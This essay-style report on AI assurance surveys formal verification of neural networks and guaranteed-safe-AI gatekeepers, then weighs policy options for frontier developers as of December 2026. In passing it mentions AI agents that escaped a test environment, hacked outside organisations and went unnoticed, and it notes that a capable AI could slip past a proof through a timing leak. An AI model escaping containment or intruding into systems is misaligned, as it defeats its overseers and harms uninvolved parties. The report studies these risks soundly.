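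Networks that control machines are a more promising case, because engineers can often state the goal in numbers. Suppose a network controls a room's heating, and e is the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. If the gap halves at every step, e² falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the room approaches the desired temperature however long the system runs. A quantity that always falls like this is called a *Lyapunov function*. A verifier only has to check that it falls in one step from every allowed state, which is far easier than examining endless future steps. Researchers now train a second network to find such a function when no person can, and a checker then tests the result. The proof still depends on the equations that describe the room, so it could fail if, for example, someone opens a window.

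### Proofs about small transformers

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate some very small transformers are, the type of network used in language models. They trained 151 of them to pick the largest number from a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. Lists of eight numbers would require about 280 trillion runs.

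The researchers shortened the proofs by using what they had learned about how the models work. These models mostly find the answer by giving the most weight to the largest number in the list and copying it. A proof can therefore concentrate on the largest number, the last number and the wrong number most likely to be copied instead, and assume the worst about the rest. That leaves at most 64³ combinations to check, about 262,000, and this count no longer grows rapidly as the list gets longer.

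The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, so a model that was right almost every time might be guaranteed only a noticeably lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful understanding of the model gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, small irregularities in the learned numbers with no apparent pattern. Each does little harm, but without a way to describe them, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction at once. The bounds in the x − x example are too wide for the same reason.

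Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods for AI security, considers this roughly a negative result. By his account, the computation needed for the best proofs grew only a little more slowly than the cube of the model's size, even with a toy task and toy models. At cubic growth, a model a thousand times as wide would need a billion times the computation, before counting its extra layers. He calls applying formal methods to the learned part of a system a "nonstarter".

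Some later work is more encouraging, though on a similar scale. In late 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, studied small networks that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. Their proofs ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A frontier model would need a far greater speedup. Gross and colleagues also wanted to use proof length to measure how well researchers understand a network, and the computing demands that trouble Dougherty matter less for that purpose.

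Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois most directly disputes the common view that formal methods can't scale to frontier models. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026) describes methods that certify chatbots, guide what they write and build agents that provably obey stated rules. These methods are useful, but most of them don't prove anything about the model's learned weights.

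Guiding a model with formal rules can mean, for example, using ordinary software to remove every possible next word that would break a rule. If the output must be a valid date, the software blocks a thirteenth month. The guarantee comes from the software, so it would hold even for a terrible model, though the model might still choose the wrong date. Singh's group had earlier certified a chatbot's conversations by sampling them from a precisely defined collection and calculating a bound on how often the model gives a catastrophic answer. The bound applies only to that collection, and an attacker can choose a conversation outside it. Singh and Dougherty disagree less than they seem to, because Dougherty also wants to place verified software around an unverified model.

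### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for such software doesn't require anyone to understand the AI model. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

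Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a reservoir. The world model describes rainfall, the flow of water and the strength of the dam. The specification requires the chance of a flood in the next ten years to stay below one in a million. The AI may propose any plan, but the gates move only if the verifier accepts a proof that the plan meets the specification.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If d is the most by which the model's probability for any event can differ from the true one, then

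P(flood in reality) ≤ P(flood in the world model) + d.

If a proof limits the probability of failure to one in a million, but the physical model it relies on could add an error of up to 1%, the system is only guaranteed to fail no more than about 1% of the time. Proof can make the first figure arbitrarily small, but the model's error depends on measurements of things like rain and concrete.

Most of the criticism concerns this second term. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs. At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He also pointed out that a proof about a machine depends on the machine's physical condition, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it.

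Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs with random inputs, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argued that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines which make DNA should first have to verify that the DNA is safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could verify the much weaker property that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, but a new pathogen would pass that check.

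Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson that physicists do know the laws that govern everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models built on them. This is the weakest part of his case, because knowing the laws doesn't help much if nobody can calculate what follows from them. Another critic replied that someone who knew only the fundamental equations could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. Engineers learn that from experiments, and use different approximations for different jobs.

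His other replies are stronger. People can design new systems so that a proof is possible, as the seL4 team did, instead of verifying arbitrary ones. They also don't have to trust the AI that produces a design, since a simple checker can examine the proof that comes with it. He was mainly concerned with infrastructure, such as cryptography, software and the hardware that AI runs on, where precise descriptions already exist. He also expected AI to become very good at writing proofs by about 2026, and results such as the verified xv6 kernel suggest that he was roughly right. That progress makes proofs easier to produce but does not reduce d.

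Proponents also have partial answers to the problem of d. Engineers can describe a whole set of possible worlds, such as every plausible pattern of rainfall, and prove the bound for all of them. They can also compare the world model with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. Aviation already uses monitors of this kind. Both methods are good engineering, but they fail when the real world lies outside the set and the difference is detected too late to act on.

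A developer may be able to prove that a program is safe from attack, since the proof concerns the program's own code. Proving that the program never damages other systems is especially hard, because the developer would need to describe everything it might interact with. One critic imagined a program that sends normal requests to an old database on the internet and happens to trigger a bug that nobody knows about.

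Hatfield-Dodds also objected to building verified tools in place of generally capable AI. He welcomed the tools but thought hand-written software would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thought a world with only tools would be unstable. A few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and carrying out the answer.

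Dougherty takes a middle position. He regards verified software as one layer of defence among several, since a very capable AI could probably still escape through a timing leak or some other route that the proof doesn't cover. In one arrangement he supports, an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by the AI's overseers. This works for code that takes an input and returns an output, such as a sorting program. Most of what people want agents to do requires code that acts on the world, for example by sending an email, and he admits that extending the arrangement to such code is a distant prospect.

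### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA has made the largest public investment in these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple led it at first. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers" like the one on the reservoir.

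In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a second statement of its aims, *Safeguarded AI*, which gives two reasons for the change. The first was that frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million from training its own specialised models to building verification tools. Ammann doesn't explain the connection, but commercial models had become good at writing proofs by then, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. The second was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

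The new plan starts with cybersecurity. Ammann wants open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together, with people concentrating on the specifications and assumptions. Existing proof tools were built for humans, and she expects agents to need proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems come later, if the tools allow. The programme still funds research on proofs about neural controllers, but it no longer relies on worldwide agreement to put every powerful model behind a verifier.

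This narrower aim is a sensible retreat from the original one. A verified encryption library protects its users even if no government adopts the wider scheme, and proofs have already worked in cryptography and operating systems. But the narrower aim leaves the behaviour of frontier models to other methods, and Ammann acknowledges that the programme itself still depends on those methods to some extent. An AI may help to write the specification as well as the proof, and a proof checker can't detect what the specification omits.

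## Should AI developers adopt stricter assurance?

Tools for assuring the software around a model have improved quickly, but someone still has to decide to use them. The developer can make that decision, or a government, court or industry body can make it instead.

### How the question arose

In 2013 and 2014 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed engineers and computer scientists who worked on high-assurance systems, to learn whether their methods could give confidence in AI far more capable than any that existed then. Among them were Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, Kathleen Fisher, who had started the DARPA programme that rebuilt Boeing's helicopter, and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool, who verified autonomous machines. Michael Fisher's approach was to prove that the decision-making part of a machine never picks an option marked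 as dangerous in its own data, though those data might be wrong. This suited machines whose decisions came from written rules, but a language model has no separate decision-making part to examine.

In November 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in two fictional dialogues that developers must design security in from the start. In one example, a worried programmer encrypts a file of users' passwords, and then has to worry about where to hide the key. A better designer changes the system so that it stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are very hard to reverse. The design no longer assumes that nobody will steal the file. Yudkowsky thought that removing assumptions does much more good than blocking attacks one at a time, and that it becomes very difficult once other code depends on the old design.

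He also argued that modest efforts achieve little on a hard problem. If each extra unit of effort doubles the odds of success, one unit raises a project with even odds from a 50% chance to 67%. A project with odds of 1 to 999 goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, and needs about ten doublings to reach an even chance. If securing a very capable AI system is a problem of the second kind, a company that adds a few checks at the end barely improves its chance of success.

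Ordinary software gives some reason to doubt this. Microsoft roughly halved the rate of critical security holes between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 without starting again. But an attacker needs only one hole, so halving the rate may not be enough. Yudkowsky had in mind an opponent that searches hard for weaknesses. Few AI systems fit that description in 2017, but OpenAI's agents of July 2026 fit it quite well.

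In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) proposed that Congress create a regulator with the authority to enforce minimum standards for both developing and releasing frontier AI. CNAS also wanted Congress to review liability law, partly because there was no consensus yet on what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

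### Why developers may do too little

A failure at an AI company often harms people who never dealt with it. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, but outsiders can bear the costs of AI companies' failures whether or not those allegations are proven.

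Kleppmann's point about proofs, that a developer gains too little from them if others bear most of the loss, applies to any safety measure. Suppose one costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss by half a percentage point. It saves

0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million

a year in expectation, so society gains $15 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, it saves $2.5 million for its $10 million and is $7.5 million worse off. The measure pays for the developer only if it bears at least 40% of the loss. A perfectly rational company, with accurate information and no ill will, would therefore turn down a precaution worth two and a half times its price.

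Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees. The law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports his view that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. This view has some merit. A developer that caused a disaster would lose customers and staff, and perhaps its freedom to operate, so it may bear much more of the loss than a court would make it pay. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view. But a developer's reputation suffers only if people find out what happened. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Companies also share a reputation to some extent, so competitors bear part of the damage when one company is careless.

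The second argument for stricter assurance is that some failures can't be repaired afterwards. Commercial software developers can release early because they can send a patch to every copy. An AI company loses this ability if it publishes a model's learned numbers or has them stolen, since anyone with a copy can keep the original and run it without safeguards. Delaying release doesn't remove the danger either. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that an advanced model may do harm before release, through misuse by insiders, theft or its own actions.

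Agents and attackers also change which faults matter. A fault that occurs once in a trillion uses is hardly worth removing if only ordinary customers use the program, but an agent that can read the code and try variations might find it in an afternoon. Peter Norvig's defence of cheap, buggy software weighed failures by how often they occur in ordinary use, which is a poor guide when an agent or attacker is looking for them.

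### Objections and replies

#### Immature standards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on AI risk, and reports that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. A law written now could therefore require developers to follow a bad practice.

A regulator in 2018 who wanted an equivalent of aviation's strictest coverage test might reasonably have chosen the count of activated neurons. When evidence against that measure emerged two years later, companies would already have hired staff and bought tools to meet the requirement.

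Something similar did happen with passwords. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice that led many organisations to require special characters and regular password changes. People responded with small, predictable changes, such as from "Summer1!" to "Summer2!". NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but many organisations still enforce the old rules.

This objection is strong against detailed rules for the model itself but much weaker against rules for the conventional software around it. Engineers have known for decades how to test a network connection, give each task its own login and decide in advance who must stop a test. Discoveries about neural networks are unlikely to show that these practices were mistakes. For the model, a regulator can require an argument supported by evidence and let the developer choose the method, as Daniel Jackson recommended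 for other software. This flexibility requires competent people to judge each argument, and such people are scarce.

#### Paperwork

Strict assurance can produce documents without making a system safer, as the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft did. It also takes time from the people best able to find faults. If a safety team of 50 spends two days a week writing documents for a regulator, it loses the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. A certificate may also reassure managers who would otherwise keep asking questions.

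Nobody has shown how to prevent this entirely. But some paperwork is worth having: in June 2026 OpenAI lacked, among other things, a clear written rule about who had to stop a test. A regulator could ask which decision each document might change, and drop the documents for which nobody has an answer. Inspectors could also spend more of their time on practical tests, because an inspector learns more from spending five minutes trying to reach the internet from inside a test environment than from reading the company's isolation policy.

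#### Delay

Useful products save time, money and sometimes lives, and longer checks delay those benefits. If a model would bring its users $500 million of benefit a month, a two-month delay would cost them $1 billion. To justify that delay, the checks would have to cut the chance of a $5 billion loss by at least 20 percentage points, which few checks could do.

Strict approval requirements can make people less safe. Devices that warn a pilot when the wing is close to losing lift were available for small aircraft for years, but the effort and cost of getting them approved kept many owners from installing them. The Federal Aviation Administration simplified approval in 2014 for this reason. Strict approval of AI could cause similar harm in many cases, because the same model that helps an attacker find security holes also helps defenders close them.

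OpenAI makes a related argument for wide release. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who want power spread widely so that more people can help society withstand AI's failures. They compare this to how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer.

The comparison supports stricter assurance at least as well, since governments also required manufacturers to fit seat belts. Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the size of the possible loss. If that loss is $500 billion instead of $5 billion, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points justifies the two-month delay. The objection therefore holds for most products and most checks, but not for the few failures that could be enormous or for precautions that take minutes.

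#### Rivals

A careful company may lose business to a careless one. Suppose two competing developers can each take a precaution that costs $10 million and spares the developer $30 million of its own expected losses, but delays its release by a month. If both take the precaution, each gains $20 million. If only one does, the delay shifts $50 million of business to its rival, leaving the careful company $30 million worse off and the rival $50 million better off. Each company therefore does better by skipping the precaution whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both took it than if both skipped it.

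This is a good argument against relying on one company to restrain itself, but it also supports a rule that binds all companies. Developers have begun to argue for such a rule themselves. Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki, in a post of 22 November 2026, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers can understand and monitor models better. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better models score lower.

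Perplexity is useful because a company can measure it long before a model does anything dangerous. But the score depends on the text that testers choose, and two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in hacking ability if one has had more reinforcement learning. Pachocki also wants other measures, and has not said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. A government can set conditions for every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based, but it has much less control over training abroad. The objection therefore still largely applies to measures that would slow a country's developers by many months. It is not a reason for a developer to skip checking its network settings, because that check could not give any rival an advantage.

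#### Large firms

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $20 million bill is 0.2% of $10 billion in revenue but 20% of $100 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects that some developers know this gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging".

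Europe's privacy law provides evidence for his worry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for these suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the strictest duties, as California did by applying them only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But danger depends on what a model can do, and a small company might train a dangerous one. A rule graded by severity would have to cover that company too. Public money for testing could ease the burden, but large firms would probably keep some advantage.

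### Early release and iteration

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed a middle course between strict rules and none. Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, joined Anthropic soon afterwards and is married to its president. He starts from the immaturity of the field. American nuclear regulators quantify a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators measure effects on health that they define in advance. AI risks are broader and vaguer, and many concern systems that don't exist yet, so there are no accidents to count.

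Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop. Some people would hold back AI until then, while others would hold back regulation. He finds both options unattractive because the wait could be so long. He wants companies to treat safety practices as they treat products, releasing a rough version early and improving it. His example is the *if-then commitment*, a company's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. He asks critics to worry less about how rigorous the first version is and more about how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

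The results so far are mixed. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published them by December 2025. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risks, which triggered stronger protections. Without the policies, each company would have had to devise those protections under pressure to release a model.

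But a company that can revise its promises can also weaken them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause sets conditions, including a public announcement, but it makes OpenAI's commitment depend partly on what its rivals do.

Iteration also works only if someone notices the failures and everyone survives them. Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company could not learn from it during that time. The method suits frequent, small failures, because developers can learn from the mistakes in one version when they build the next. Yudkowsky's argument concerns failures that leave no chance of a second version. Karnofsky recognises the danger and warns that firm evidence about some risks may arrive only when the risks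 do, but he answers that slower methods would come even later. This is a persuasive reason to start early, but a less persuasive reason to let the company decide when its first version is good enough.

### Policy options

| Option | What makes a developer comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Its own judgement and reputation | It can withdraw when the practice becomes expensive |
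| Standards body | Pressure from other members | Little effect if the body can't punish anyone |
| Required audits | An outsider's report | The auditor may depend on the company for fees and access |
| Liability | The prospect of paying damages | The loss may exceed what the company can pay |
| Licensing | Without approval, it may not train or release | Officials need criteria that don't yet exist for models |
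| Graded requirements | Depends on who enforces them | Somebody must judge severity in advance |

In other industries, how well a standards body works has depended on how it checks and enforces its standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares the results in front of all the chief executives. It works partly because its ratings affect insurance and because it is backed by a government regulator that can close a plant. The chemical industry started its own scheme in the 1980s, at first without outside checks or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had cut their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that never joined.

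The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI developer, but auditors chosen and paid by the developer have the same conflict of interest.

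Liability lets the developer, which knows the most about its own system, choose the precautions. But the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that it works badly when victims may never sue or when the harm exceeds the company's assets, and both problems arise with AI. Suppose a company has assets of $50 billion, and a measure that costs $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would save society an expected $1 billion a year. The company can lose at most $50 billion, so it would expect to save at most $50 million a year and would decline the measure, even if the law made it fully liable. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate losses, but no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

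Licensing, which aviation uses, deals with such losses before they happen. It suits cases where officials can define a safe system. Today they could do this for a test environment, but only partly for a general-purpose model. Without good criteria, a licensing office would probably either approve any application with enough documents or refuse nearly all of them.

Grading requirements by severity determines how much evidence a developer needs but leaves open who enforces the requirements, so it can be combined with any of the other options. A developer might apply the strictest grade to the barriers around a model that can attack computers, with a complete check of every route, separate reviewers and a test before each run. A tool that pays refunds would need less, and the layout of chat replies would need only ordinary tests. This concentrates effort where failure would be most dangerous.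 However, a mistaken grade at the start weakens every later step, as Boeing's classification of MCAS shows. An agent that gets from an unimportant service into an important one creates the same problem, so each component's grade has to reflect what an intruder could reach from it.

### The position in December 2026

Governments and companies have announced a great deal since the summer, but most of it is voluntary.

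| Measure | What it asks for | Is it enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, a monitoring team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| American incident guidance | Ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model and notice of serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
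| New York's RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois | A framework similar to California's | Under state law |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of the most capable models, reduction of serious risks, security and incident reports | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
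| UK AI Security Institute's proposals | Technical best practice, worked out with developers | No |
| Developers' standards body | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not yet decided |

#### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed an AI safety accord on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls and leaves open the possibility of later federal legislation. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) confirms that the accord is voluntary.

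The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is also to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Even so, an outside auditor with real access would improve on current practice at most developers.

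American agencies have also issued guidance on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that containment works before agents resume and notifying the government. These correspond closely to the summer's failures.

#### State law

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't say how strict the framework must be, and doesn't require an independent audit. A $1 million fine is also much less than the $10 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example, so the law works mainly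 by making companies disclose what they do.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them choose their practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. The report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California should build on the law with better information on serious incidents and more capacity to assess models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

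Making companies follow their own promises encourages them to keep those promises vague, because vague promises are the safest legally. California's lawsuit against OpenAI adds to this pressure because it alleges, in part, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If the state wins, a court could set assurance requirements before any legislature does.

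#### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order changes and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. These powers are new, so it is unclear how willing the Commission will be to use them. The Act requires suitable evaluations but does not set a failure rate or a standard of proof.

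*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that some risks now appear during development, before release. The institute wants to work with developers on good practice, which could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it can't compel companies to share their models.

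That weakness became visible in September when, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By mid-October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), but the measures he announced mostly concern defending essential services and responding to incidents.

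The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy. The missing measures include legal powers to examine models, independent checks of safety claims, enforceable containment during training, mandatory incident reports, a power to stop a dangerous activity and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can undo. The committee can only recommend laws.

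#### The developers' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) later said that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

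The companies' model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA's authority comes largely from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and from a government agency that approves its rules. A body that developers could decline to join, without a regulator's backing, would start out more like the early chemical industry scheme.

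The political situation may change soon. According to do Rosario, Democrats made sweeping gains in the November elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, so a federal law with binding assurance requirements would need either his consent or enough votes to override a veto.
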